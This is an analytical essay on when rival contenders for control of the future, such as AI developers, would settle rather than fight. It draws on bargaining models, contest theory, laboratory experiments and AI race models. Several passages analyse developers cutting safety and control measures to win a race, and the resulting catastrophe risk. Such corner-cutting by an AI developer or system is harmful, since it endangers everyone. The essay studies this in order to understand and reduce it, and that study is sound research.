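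Similar restrictions could help a contender that wants only to prevent suffering, and so may gain nothing from a simple division of territory. Suppose its rival wants as much computation as possible, and a painless algorithm is 5% less efficient than a painful one. The rival could take all the resources but use only the painless algorithm. It would get 95% of the value of total victory, and the other side would get everything it wanted. Both sides have linear values, and at even odds each would get about twice what it could expect from a contest.

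Suppose each side scores a hybrid on a scale where 0 is as good as its rival's ideal use of the same resources and 1 is as good as its own. Both sides do better by filling the universe with the hybrid than by entering a contest with even odds that wastes no resources, provided both scores are above 0.5. If the sides can combine the hybrid with other uses, the two scores only have to add up to more than 1. For example, suppose the hybrid scores 0.9 for one side and 0.3 for the other. If they devote 60% of the resources to the hybrid and the rest to the second side's ideal, the first side gets 0.54 and the second gets 0.58, both more than the 0.5 each would expect from the contest.

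### When linear views disagree about details

Forethought doubts that contenders would gain much from trading with each other if their values are linear in resources and don't discount the future. Such contenders want the most value from every unit of matter and energy. If the best use of resources is very specific on each view, a compromise is unlikely to do much better than dividing the resources and letting each side use its share as it likes. How much this matters depends on how many contenders will hold such views.

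Even people who seem to agree could disagree about the details. Forethought considers two people who both become classical utilitarians, and so want as much pleasure as possible. They would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. If there are no objective moral facts, Forethought sees little reason to expect them to choose the same answers from so many possibilities.

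A simple model shows when a compromise would fail. Suppose two sides disagree about four features of the ideal mind, and a compromise gives each side its way on two. If each wrong feature reduces a mind's value by 30%, the compromise is worth 0.7², or 0.49, to each side. A side's own ideal is worth 1 to it, and the rival's ideal, with all four features wrong, is worth 0.24. An even gamble between the two ideals therefore averages 0.62, which is better than the compromise. This holds for a reduction of any size, because if the compromise is worth *x*, the rival's ideal is worth *x*², and the gamble's average of (1 + *x*²)/2 is greater than *x* unless *x* is 1.

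The result depends on how errors combine. If each wrong feature instead subtracted a quarter of the full value, the compromise and the gamble would both be worth 0.5. If the first few errors did little damage and later ones did more, the compromise would be worth more than the gamble.

The gain from compromise also depends on whether both sides care about the same features. Suppose that getting either of two features wrong halves the outcome's value to the first side, while getting either of the other two wrong reduces it by only 2%. The second side has the opposite priorities. Each side still values the other's ideal at 0.24 and the gamble at 0.62, but a compromise that gives each side its two crucial features is worth 0.96 to both. Two sides with very specific values therefore have little to gain from compromise only if they are specific about the same features.

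This makes the example of blissful and wise beings less certain. Forethought notes in the same essay that pleasure and preference satisfaction are fairly well correlated today, since things like good health improve both. But a life designed for the greatest possible pleasure might be a uniform state of bliss with hardly any preferences. If wisdom also limits bliss, a hybrid that looks excellent by today's standards could score badly once each side knows how to build exactly what it wants.

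### Why similar views may trade less

Forethought gives an example of a possible "narcissism of small differences", in which two people have less to offer each other because their values are similar. Annie and Bob both care about worship and want resources for it, but they worship different deities and agree that nobody can worship both at once. Either of them could probably gain more by trading with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment.

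The example assumes Annie sees no value in Bob's worship. If she thought it was half as good as her own, losing to him would still be worth 0.5 to her. But an even contest and an even split would both be worth 0.75, so she still wouldn't gain by settling. Valuing a rival's project makes losing less bad, but it doesn't give the two sides anything to trade. If she thought his worship was just as good as hers, they would have no conflict.

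Similar views also don't always lead to similar demands. Two utilitarians might disagree only about whether to create happy minds now or wait until technology can create more of them, and they could divide resources by time. Two contenders who share no moral views might still need the same stars.

### Demands that exclude each other

Some demands are incompatible. One reader of *Stratified Utopia* objected that two people can each consider the other's utopia worse than nothing. The reader argued that they "just can't compromise" if one sees nature as a pit of suffering and the other thinks that living in an environment managed by AI would be torture for everyone.

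The essay's author replied that this is possible but probably rare. People who are most troubled by suffering in nature tend to care about suffering everywhere, so they should care far more about distant galaxies than about Earth. They could let the other side keep Earth's wild places in exchange for influence elsewhere. The author cited Tomasik as someone with this kind of view. Tomasik's ecologists and welfarists are in much the same position as the reader's two people, and he found them a compromise even on Earth by asking which animals the ecologists cared about most.

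The reader objected that Tomasik and people who value nature for its own sake both exist, so somebody will lose out in any future. That is true, but a deal is still possible if each side prefers its share to the risk of losing everything. The reader also expected human values to diverge much further once people had unlimited power, and thought that the essay's proposed future would waste more than 90% of the universe's value. This objection is harder to answer because nobody knows what people would want under those conditions.

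The author conceded two difficult cases. The first is a value system that cares only about suffering on Earth and counts any amount as complete failure. Its rival can't win it over by offering galaxies, and if the rival insists on keeping wild animals that suffer there, only one of them can be satisfied. The second is the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, where some people would mourn if the Jewish Temple were never rebuilt and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it.

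## The costs of fighting and the costs of settling

If two contenders are indifferent to risk, value the same resources linearly and agree on the odds, they can gain from settling only by avoiding the contest's deadweight cost, which is the value that fighting destroys. The width of the bargaining range then equals the two sides' combined costs of fighting, as in Fearon's $100 example. But monitoring and defending a settlement is also costly, so they gain from settling only if fighting would cost more.

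### Who bears the damage

Fighting can damage the prize. If a war would destroy a fraction *d* of it, as in Powell's model, the two sides' expected values from fighting add up to 1 − *d*, which leaves *d* to bargain over. If the odds are 90/10 and a war would destroy a tenth of the prize, the stronger side would accept as little as 81% and the weaker side as little as 9%. The stronger side expects to lose nine times as much from the damage because it is nine times as likely to win the prize.

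The people who decide whether to fight may gain from a war that harms their own country. Powell describes a country with two factions, where winning a war helps the ruling faction stay in power. Suppose whichever faction rules must give the other a fifth of the country's resources. The ruling faction has a 50% chance of keeping power if it settles and a 90% chance if it fights and wins. At even odds of victory, a country acting as a single agent would settle, but the ruling faction would rather fight than take any deal the rival country would accept, unless the war would destroy more than about 19% of the prize.

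### The standard model of a contest

Contenders also use up resources trying to win. Economists often study this with a model that Gordon Tullock published in 1980, in which a contender's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013), in *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, apply it to two equal contenders with linear values. Let *v* be the value of the prize, *x* one contender's effort and *y* the other's, all in the same units. The first contender expects to gain

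*vx*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*

It adds effort until one more unit brings in only as much as it costs, which happens when

*vy*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1

The other contender does the same, so their efforts are equal. Setting *x* = *y* gives *v*/(4*x*) = 1, so each contender's effort is *v*/4.

Two equal contenders each spend a quarter of the prize competing, so together they waste half of it. Each has an even chance of winning, worth half the prize, and so nets a quarter after subtracting what it spent. If they had split the prize evenly without competing, each would have had half. With *n* equal contenders, the same calculation gives a total waste of (*n* − 1)/*n*, so five would use up 80% of the prize and net 4% each, instead of the 20% each would get from an even split. The waste is smaller if effort has less influence on who wins. For example, if the odds depended on the square root of each side's effort,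 two contenders would waste only a quarter of the prize.

Contenders get these savings only if they settle early, because neither can recover its quarter after spending it. If fighting would then do no further damage, two linear contenders face an even gamble for whatever is left, and they gain nothing by splitting it instead.

How they agree to divide the prize also matters. Suppose they replace the winner-take-all contest with a rule that gives each side a share of the prize equal to its share of the total effort. A linear contender values a 60% share as much as a 60% chance of everything, so each side again spends effort worth a quarter of the prize. They can avoid this waste only by fixing their shares in advance or limiting the effort.

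### Costs next to the whole future

In a contest on Earth for control of the reachable universe, nobody could spend a quarter of the prize's value, *v*. If each contender's total resources are far below *v*/4, Tullock's model implies that both will spend everything they have. Their odds stay even, and what they spend is tiny compared with the prize.

Bostrom and colleagues note that a long delay in using the 10^18 to 10^20 reachable stars may not matter much to patient actors. For a patient contender with linear values, a war that destroyed several cities would reduce the value of the future by far less than one part in 10^18, if civilisation recovered and went on to settle the stars. If people could use those stars for a billion years, a decade's delay would lose about one hundred-millionth of their value. The bargaining range would be as narrow as these losses, so even a slight loss from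 keeping an agreement could eliminate it.

A risk of ruining everything is different, because the expected loss grows with the prize. For a linear contender, a 1% chance that the contest leaves nothing for anyone is as bad as a certain loss of 1% of the prize, or between 10^16 and 10^18 stars. It is also as bad as delaying a billion-year future by ten million years. When linear contenders want the same resources, the case for settling depends almost entirely on whether the contest carries such a risk.

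Less patient contenders would weigh fighting and settling differently. Bostrom and colleagues point out that superintelligence might soon lead to technology that stops ageing, so people who care a lot about their own survival could have strong reasons to want it quickly. Someone with a 3% chance of dying each year has about a 26% chance of dying within a decade. A contender's leader who faced that risk could care more about a ten-year delay than about the fate of distant stars.

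Hatred can turn the risk of ruin into a reason to fight. Suppose each of two contenders values a unit of resources at +1 if it holds the unit and −3 if its rival does. An even split of one unit is worth −1 to each, and so is a costless contest for it at even odds. If the contest also has a 10% chance of destroying everything, an outcome worth 0 to both, its value rises to −0.9, so both would choose it over the split.

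### How haste puts everything at risk

A race to build advanced AI could create this kind of risk. Bostrom and colleagues expect racing developers to invest less in safety research and to be less willing to accept delays to install and test control methods. The developers might also reject control methods that made their systems less capable.

*Racing to the precipice* models an AI race in which each team's capability is a random number and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

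Suppose capabilities range from 0 to 1, nobody knows any team's capability, and each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *t*, its chance of finishing first rises by *t*. Finishing first is worth *s*, the chance that the team's AI avoids disaster, so the team gains *st*. But with *n* equal teams, it would have finished first 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut makes its own AI more dangerous, for an expected loss of *t*/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = 1/*n*, so the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

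Contenders waste the same fractions in Tullock's model, and two teams again net a quarter of the prize each instead of half. But here the teams gain speed by risking the prize itself, so they can lose half the future even if they own only a few data centres.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 2, cutting safety would improve a team's chances less, and two teams would take no risks. They would also take none if each considered a rival's success only half as bad as a disaster. The risk with two teams would rise from 50% to 67% if each team knew only its own capability, or if both teams' capabilities were public. Inspections under an agreement could therefore make a race more dangerous if the agreement later collapsed.

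*Superintelligence 28*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, includes an objection from the researcher Miles Brundage. He doubts that developers always have to choose between safety and capability. Customers might prefer companies that behave ethically, for example, and systems that work closely with people might need to be safe to be useful.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI companies moving from systems that can automate machine learning engineering to systems that surpass human scientists in every field. In the model, this takes 18 months if the companies race. A common rule that served their joint interests would extend it to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%, mainly because safety researchers would have longer to learn. The 75% is an assumption rather than an estimate, and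 comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Slowing down could also increase the risk if the danger came mostly from having powerful systems in use and researchers learned little about safety in the extra time, because a longer transition would prolong exposure to those systems.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that racers will not hold back, however large the catastrophe, if it would strike them all equally. A developer that expects its rivals to take the same risk anyway cannot protect itself by waiting. But an agreement that binds everyone would remove the risk, so the danger widens the bargaining range even when it deters no individual racer.

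People may also take more risks when they are losing. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier moves. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain their choices.

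### What it costs to keep an agreement

The common rule in Gan's model delays the prize by 51 months. The paper assumes that companies discount the future by 0.25% a month, so the delay reduces the prize's value to them by about 12%. That loss is small compared with a 75% chance of catastrophe, but it would be too large to accept if racing carried only a 5% risk. A contender that does not discount the future would lose almost nothing from the delay.

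An agreement that requires less of its parties may also achieve less. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each company still gains as much by speeding up. If one company slows down alone, its rivals only partly match it, and the risk falls much less than under a common rule.

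Contenders might also keep their own AI projects going in case the deal collapses, and so pay for the same research twice. They would need inspectors, and probably some means of punishing a party that broke the deal. Kimbrough and Sheremeta acknowledge that even binding contracts can't prevent conflict if enforcement is too expensive.

The largest cost could be permanent deterrence. In 1953, President Eisenhower thought the United States could deter a Soviet nuclear attack, but that paying to do so indefinitely might drive it to war or to some form of dictatorship. He wrote to his secretary of state that they might have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to start a war at the best available moment.

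Powell turned this dilemma into a model. Two states share resources worth 1 in each period, and spend *m*₁ and *m*₂ of them on arms. As long as they keep the peace, they have 1 − *m*₁ − *m*₂ left to enjoy. If they fight, the winner takes everything and never has to arm again, but the war permanently destroys a fraction *d*. When both sides are very patient, at least one prefers war if

*d* < *m*₁ + *m*₂ + (1 − *d*)*f*

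where *f* is the difference between a state's chance of winning if it attacks first and its chance if its rival does.

Suppose that each side spends 3% of the total on arms and neither gains anything by attacking first. Peace leaves 94% of the total. A war that destroyed 5% would leave 95%, so no division could make both sides prefer peace. If war would destroy 10%, they could settle. But if each side would have a 55% chance of winning if it attacked first and a 45% chance if it were attacked, *f* is 0.1 and the right-hand side rises to 15%. At least one side would then prefer war again.

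McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, show why caring about the future can make contenders less peaceful when the loser of a war is gone for good. If the loser could retaliate, contenders that care about the future might be more peaceful, since they would have more to lose.

In a simple example, two equal sides share 100 units in each period, and each must spend 5 on arms for as long as both survive. A war would destroy half of one period's 100 units, costing each side 25 on average, but it would also end the need for arms, saving each side an average of 5 in every later period. If each period counts for 80% as much as the one before, those savings are worth 20 to each side, so they settle. At 90%, the savings are worth 45, so they fight. McBride and Skaperdas also tested the idea in a laboratory, where participants chose conflict more often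 when the game was more likely to continue.

Other costs and benefits can make peace the better choice again. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2023) add trade between the two sides, which a war would end. *The Costs of Conflict* (Smith, Houser and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments that built on McBride and Skaperdas's. In these, war was more destructive the more the two sides had armed, which made cooperation more likely.

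The comparison also changes if a winner would still need arms to guard against rebels or its own distant colonies. If this took as many resources as deterring a rival, winning would not save any resources on defense.

This problem is serious for patient contenders with linear values because the resources needed for deterrence, unlike the damage from a war on Earth, could grow with the prize. If two contenders always spent 1% of their combined resources defending their galaxies against each other, they would lose as much as from a 1% risk of ruin. They would then lose less by fighting a brief war that could not ruin everything. But if they could secure their shares once, using an amount of resources that stayed small as their holdings grew, even a tiny risk of war ruining everything would make settling worthwhile.

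For two such contenders with the same demands, the width of the bargaining range therefore equals the deadweight cost of the contest minus the total cost of keeping the agreement. If that difference is negative, they can gain from settling only if something else makes up for it, such as diminishing returns or complementary demands.

### Bargaining in the laboratory

In *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, Clarke and Sopher (2017) tested whether people settle when the alternative is winner-take-all. They had 107 students play 12 rounds of a bargaining game in pairs. Each pair had 10 units, split either 5 and 5 or 7 and 3. Each player decided how many units to keep for defence and how many to put into a shared pot, and the experimenters added 1 unit to the pot. Each player then demanded a share of it. If the demands added up to more than the pot, either player could accept what the other's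 demand left over. If neither did, a random draw gave one of them the whole pot, and keeping more for defence raised a player's chance of winning.

In one version, a player's chance of winning equalled their share of the total defence spending. The theory predicted that players who were indifferent to risk would each put 3 units into defence, leaving a pot of 5, and that no pair would ever settle. An even chance of 5 units is worth 2.5, but players could only demand whole units, so one of them would have had to accept 2 to settle. But pairs settled in 40% of rounds across all versions of the game. Players with equal endowments put an average of 3.33 units into defence in this version, which was not significantly more than predicted. They still wasted most of what they had, because the pot would have been largest if neither had spent anything on defence.

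Clarke and Sopher could not tell whether the players who compromised were risk-averse or generous. Players who made cautious choices in a separate set of lotteries were no more likely to compromise. Among players who compromised, about a third had spent more on defence than predicted, which suggests caution, and about a third had spent less, which suggests generosity.

Kimbrough and Sheremeta tested whether one side could pay the other not to fight. Their 104 students competed for a prize of 60 tokens in Tullock's contest, with a new partner in each of 30 rounds. Some pairs had no way to avoid the contest. In others, one player could first offer the other a payment. A player who accepted a binding payment had to leave the prize to the first player, while one who accepted a non-binding payment could keep the money and still fight.

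| Type of payment | Predicted joint gain (tokens) | Actual joint gain (tokens) | Pairs that avoided conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 1.4 | Not possible |
| Non-binding | 30 | 18.7 | 14% |
| Binding | 60 | 42.8 | 68% |

Without payments, players spent an average of 29.3 tokens each, almost twice the 15 that the model predicts, so their combined spending nearly equalled the prize. Real contests might waste even more than Tullock's model suggests. With non-binding payments, some players did not fight, and those who did spent less. In theory, these payments should have had no effect, because anyone who received one could still profit by fighting.

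Binding payments worked much better, but players still rejected about a third of the offers. Rejected offers averaged 23.3 tokens, even though players in that group earned only about 3.5 on average when they fought. Kimbrough and Sheremeta suggest that some people enjoy winning for its own sake, and mention earlier experiments in which people spent money to win a prize worth nothing. Others may have turned down offers that seemed unfair, since chance alone had decided who made them. In line with this, *Why Can't We Be Friends?* reports that non-binding payments were 44% more likely to prevent conflict when players had earned their roles than when they got them at random.

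Both experiments suggest that bargaining can save much of what a contest would waste, but that people don't always accept a deal that would leave them better off. They provide little evidence of how strongly anyone would prefer half of the future to an even chance of all of it. Clarke and Sopher kept the stakes low, with a median payment of $14.20, because people should be roughly indifferent to risk when the sums are so small. Students who give up a few tokens for the pleasure of winning might not give up a galaxy for it, but people who seek control of the world may enjoy winning far more than the average student. The losers in both experiments could also play again in the next round, and no player's choices could destroy the prize for everyone.

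## Beliefs about the odds of winning

A settlement that would benefit every contender at the true odds can still fail if the contenders overestimate their own chances. Their estimates then add up to more than one, which is called mutual optimism. If both players in Fearon's $100 example are sure they would win, each values fighting at $80 ($100 minus the $20 cost), and no split gives both of them that much.

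### How much optimism a deal can survive

Let *p*₁ be the first contender's estimate of its own chance of winning, and *p*₂ the second's estimate of its own. If both have linear values, their reservation shares are *p*₁ − *c*₁ and *p*₂ − *c*₂. These leave something to bargain over only if

*c*₁ + *c*₂ > *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1

If two contenders each put their own chance of winning at 70%, their estimates add up to 40 percentage points more than 100%, so they can agree on a sure split only if their combined losses from fighting exceed 40% of the prize. When those losses are small, even slight optimism is enough to prevent a deal. For example, if the only loss from fighting comes from a 1% risk that the contest ruins everything, two contenders that value a share in proportion to its size and each put their chances at 51% would rather fight than split the prize evenly.

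Diminishing returns can keep a deal possible despite some of this error. Two contenders with square-root values and the same 70% estimates would each accept 0.7², or 49%, of the prize, which leaves 2% to bargain over even if fighting does no damage. At 71% each, they could no longer agree. Contenders with the logarithmic curve used earlier (*k* = 1,000,000) could be far more optimistic and still agree. If both put their chances at 90%, each would accept a quarter of the prize, and a deal would remain possible until both estimates reached about 95%.

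A negotiated division is also easier to accept when the two sides want different things. When the simulators took all the stars and the paperclip makers took all the planets, each side got 80% of the value of total victory. Both would accept that division even if each thought it had a 75% chance of winning everything.

Pessimism about winning makes agreement easier. If two contenders value shares of the prize linearly and each puts their own chance of winning at 40%, each would accept any share above 40%. That leaves a fifth of the prize to bargain over, even if fighting would do no damage.

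### Why rational contenders might disagree

Fearon considers three reasons why leaders might disagree about who would win. They might believe their own nationalist rhetoric about the courage of their soldiers. Their analysts might draw different conclusions from the same facts because war is complicated. Or each side might know something the other doesn't, such as its military plans or what an ally will do. Fearon counts only the third reason, private information, as a fully rational explanation. He follows the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that rational people with the same information should assign the same probability to an event.

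Robert Aumann proved a related result in 1976. Suppose two rational people start with the same prior, meaning the same beliefs before they see any evidence, and then learn different things. If their new estimates are common knowledge (each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on), the estimates must be equal.

For example, two AI companies might start by agreeing that each has an even chance of winning. Each then runs a secret test of its own system and gets a good result, which raises its estimate of its chance to 70%. If the companies share their results, each learns that its rival has equally good news. As long as the tests are independent and equally informative, the results cancel out and both companies return to 50%.

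Aumann's theorem doesn't cover people who start with different priors. Tomasik, drawing on the economist Robin Hanson, argues that they should still move towards a common prior. Each would have the other's priors if they had grown up in the other's circumstances, so neither should favour their own without some reason to think them more reliable. An engineer confident in her company's approach could ask whether she would be just as confident in a rival's if she had happened to join the rival instead.

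Tomasik acknowledges that resolving disagreements takes time and effort, and that many people reject this reasoning. He also describes a problem with being the only one to follow it. Suppose Alice thinks there are about 180 countries, Bob thinks there are about 210, and the true number is 195. If both keep their estimates, the group's average is correct. If only Bob moves to 195, the average falls to 187.5. A contender in a negotiation has an even stronger reason not to move, because admitting that its chances are lower than it thought would weaken its claim to a large share.

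Both sides would benefit from finding a deal they prefer to fighting, but each also wants the best deal for itself, which makes it hard to share information honestly. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50% if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan might no longer have worked.

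A company that is secretly ahead in AI could have a similar problem. Rivals might not believe it is ahead without a demonstration, which might help them catch up.

A risky action can be more convincing than a statement. Fearon points out that a state can mobilise its troops to show that it is willing to fight, since a less determined state would be afraid to do so. But mobilising is convincing largely because it creates a real risk of war.

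Bluffing can cause a fight even when both sides agree on the odds, because a contender may not know how much its rival would lose by fighting. Suppose two linear contenders have even odds, and the first makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. The first would lose 0.05 by fighting, and it thinks its rival is equally likely to lose 0.02 or 0.2. If it demands just under 0.52 of the prize, the rival will accept in either case. If it demands just under 0.70, the rival will accept only if it would lose 0.2 by fighting. The larger demand is worth about 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.575 on average, which is more than 0.52, so the first contender does better by making it, despite the 50% chance of a fight. The rival could say that it would lose little by fighting, but the first contender would have no reason to believe this, because the rival would say it in either case.

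### Evidence of overconfidence

Some disagreements about the odds come from overconfidence rather than private information. In *Overconfidence in wargames* (Johnson, McDermott and colleagues, 2006), people played the leaders of countries in a simulated conflict. They tended to overestimate how well they would do, and the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often. Players with more testosterone expected to do better, but this pattern did not hold among men alone or women alone, so the researchers could not separate the effect of testosterone from other differences between the sexes. Real leaders also have far more to lose than the players did, which might make them more careful.

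Advisers and institutions may not correct a leader's overconfidence. *Fortune Favours the Bold*, which uses a computer model to study overconfidence in war, notes that such biases seem even stronger in groups, organisations and states than in individuals.

Johnson and Fowler's *The evolution of overconfidence* describes a view that confidence can also improve a contender's chances, by raising ambition and morale and making bluffs more credible. In their evolutionary model, overconfidence spreads when a contested resource is worth much more than what contenders lose by competing for it. A contest for the whole future fits that description, but it happens only once. And if two rivals each believe they will probably beat the other, at least one of them is wrong.

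Tomasik is more hopeful that highly rational agents in the future will settle factual disagreements, partly because he expects competition to favour those who give weight to other people's views. Johnson and Fowler's model suggests that competition could favour overconfidence instead. Tomasik also says that there would be fewer start-ups if founders were not overconfident. If that is true of AI companies too, some of the most likely contenders may have leaders who overestimate their chances.

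### Errors about the pace of AI

People have recently badly underestimated the speed of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

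In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one such problem in September 2026. Todd had estimated a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

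Some forecasts overestimated the speed of AI progress. Todd found that AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026.

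These errors bear only indirectly on the odds of winning, because they concern how fast AI will advance rather than who will lead. If two rivals underestimate the pace by the same amount, their estimates of their own chances can still add up to one. But a faster pace can affect the odds, for example by giving a follower less time to catch up. And if experienced forecasters misjudged progress that anyone could measure, contenders have little reason to trust precise estimates of their chances in a contest that has never happened before.

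### Shares that depend on who is right

Contenders that can't agree on the odds could agree on a division that depends on what turns out to be true. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) studied this for two parties that build a machine to act for both. In one example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each values no cake at 0, half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green.

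If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. But they could tell the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by her own beliefs, and Bob expects the same by his. The colour matters to them only because it settles their bet.

Now take the two linear contenders that each put their own chances at 70%. Suppose inspectors could determine who would have won, perhaps by comparing the contenders' AI systems on a fixed date, and the contenders agree to give everything to whichever side the inspectors name. Because they disagree about who would win, each expects 70% of the prize from this bet, as much as it expects from the contest but without the losses from fighting. A lottery would require them to agree on the odds. Unless the losses from fighting were very large, they would both reject a fair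 coin flip, because each would value it at only half the prize.

The bet can also leave the loser a share. Suppose each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, and the winner gets 90% and the loser 10%. Each side then expects 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. If fighting would use up 0.05 for each side, each expects 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65 from the contest, so both prefer the bet. With these beliefs, the loser's share can be up to two and a half times what one side would use up by fighting, or 12.5% here.

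Critch's main result describes every arrangement that the parties could not change to benefit one of them without making the other worse off, with each judging by its own beliefs. After the machine observes *o*, it must choose the action that maximises

*w*₁*P*₁(*o*)*E*₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂*P*₂(*o*)*E*₂[*U*₂]

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are weights the parties agree on when they build the machine. *P*₁(*o*) is the probability the first party assigned in advance to what the machine has since observed, and *E*₁[*U*₁] is how much that party expects to get from the action, given its own beliefs. *P*₂(*o*) and *E*₂[*U*₂] are the same quantities for the second party. The machine therefore gives more weight over time to the goals of whichever party made better predictions. If the two always make the same predictions, the balance never changes.

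With equal weights and a red cake, the robot multiplies Alice's value by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving it all to Bob scores 3, so Alice gets it. If they had been only 60% sure of their predictions, giving Alice the whole cake would score 18 and splitting it would still score 20. The robot would then split it, because their disagreement would be too small to justify the risk of going without cake.

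The shift can become extreme as evidence builds up. If one party gives a probability of 60% to each of ten successive events that happen, and the other gives 40%, the first party's goals get about 58 times as much weight as the other's. When linear contenders want the same resources, even a slight difference in weight makes the machine give everything to one of them. The bet can therefore leave one value system in sole control, as a contest would.

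Critch and Russell suggest in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) that the result could also apply to contracts, treaties and joint ventures. Both papers assume that each party knows what the other believes and still doesn't want to change its mind. Aumann's theorem rules this out for rational parties with the same prior, so the bet makes sense only for parties with different priors or imperfect rationality.

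Critch also points out that parties may misreport their beliefs or exaggerate how well they would do without a deal. His formula doesn't set the initial weights, so a machine that serves only one party satisfies the formula, though the other party would never agree to it.

A bet about the future of the world also needs a question that someone can settle. If the contenders never fight, nobody will see who would have won, so they need to bet on a substitute, such as whose AI system will be stronger in two years. Each then has a reason to make its own system stronger, so the bet creates another race for the same prize. They could avoid this by betting on something neither can influence, but only if they disagree about it strongly enough.

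### Whose beliefs define "better"

When contenders disagree about the odds, a deal can be better than the contest under one set of beliefs and worse under another. Suppose two linear contenders have even odds, but each puts its own chance of winning at 70%, and each would lose a tenth of the prize's value by fighting. At the true odds, the contest is worth 0.4 of the prize to each, so both would benefit from an even split. But each thinks the contest is worth 0.6 of the prize and refuses the split.

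Pessimism can also lead both sides to settle when fighting would give each a larger share on average. For example, each side might have a 50% chance of winning but believe it has only 30%. If fighting would destroy none of the prize and settling would use up 5% of it, both would accept half of the remainder, or 47.5%, even though they would average 50% by fighting.

The bet raises a similar problem. Each side expects 70% of the prize, which adds up to 140%, so at least one must be wrong. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity". People support the same choice, but only because their differences over facts and values happen to offset each other. Alice and Bob each want the cake, and they accept the same rule because they make opposite predictions about the colour. Mongin argued that such agreement is a much weaker reason to choose an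 option than agreement based on shared beliefs.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler proposed a stricter test in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2014). Under this test, one option improves on another only if everyone involved prefers it given their own beliefs, and they would also all gain under some single set of probabilities, even if none of them believes it.

The table applies this test to the two contenders who each estimate their own chance of winning at 70%, with losses of a tenth each. In the bet, the winner takes everything.

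| Change | Do both prefer it by their own beliefs? | Could both gain under the same beliefs? |
|---|---|---|
| From the contest to an even split | No (0.6 to 0.5) | Yes |
| From an even split to the contest | Yes (0.5 to 0.6) | No |
| From the contest to the bet | Yes (0.6 to 0.7) | Yes |
| From an even split to the bet | Yes (0.5 to 0.7) | No |

The bet therefore passes as a replacement for the contest, because it avoids the losses from fighting whatever the odds are, but it fails as a replacement for an even split, because no single probability could give both sides more than half. Alice and Bob's bet fails for the same reason. Alice does better than splitting the cake only if the chance of red is above two thirds, and Bob only if it is below one third.

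Going to war instead of splitting the prize also fails the test, even though both sides want to fight. The test doesn't favour the even split over war either, because both contenders reject the split. A mediator who is sure that the odds are even could tell them, perhaps correctly, that both would gain from the split, but they would have no reason to sign until they changed their minds. We have to use the contenders' own beliefs to predict whether they will settle, but judging whether settling would benefit them requires beliefs that could be true of both at once.

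### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

Contenders may find it easier to agree early, before they have much private information to disagree about. Suppose two linear contenders both think the odds are even, and each would lose 5% of the prize by fighting. That leaves a tenth of the prize to bargain over. A year later, each has secretly had encouraging results and puts its own chance of winning at 60%. Each now needs at least 55% of the prize to settle, so they can no longer agree on a sure split, even if the true odds haven't changed.

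Bostrom and colleagues call the present uncertainty about who will build advanced AI a partial "veil of ignorance". The phrase comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing what position they would have in it. Real contenders know more than Rawls's people do. Bostrom and colleagues accept that some places are likelier than others to produce advanced AI, and since they wrote, a few companies have moved well ahead of everyone else. But Cotra describes those companies as within months of one another, and as long as that remains true, none can be nearly certain of winning, so none can demand almost everything.

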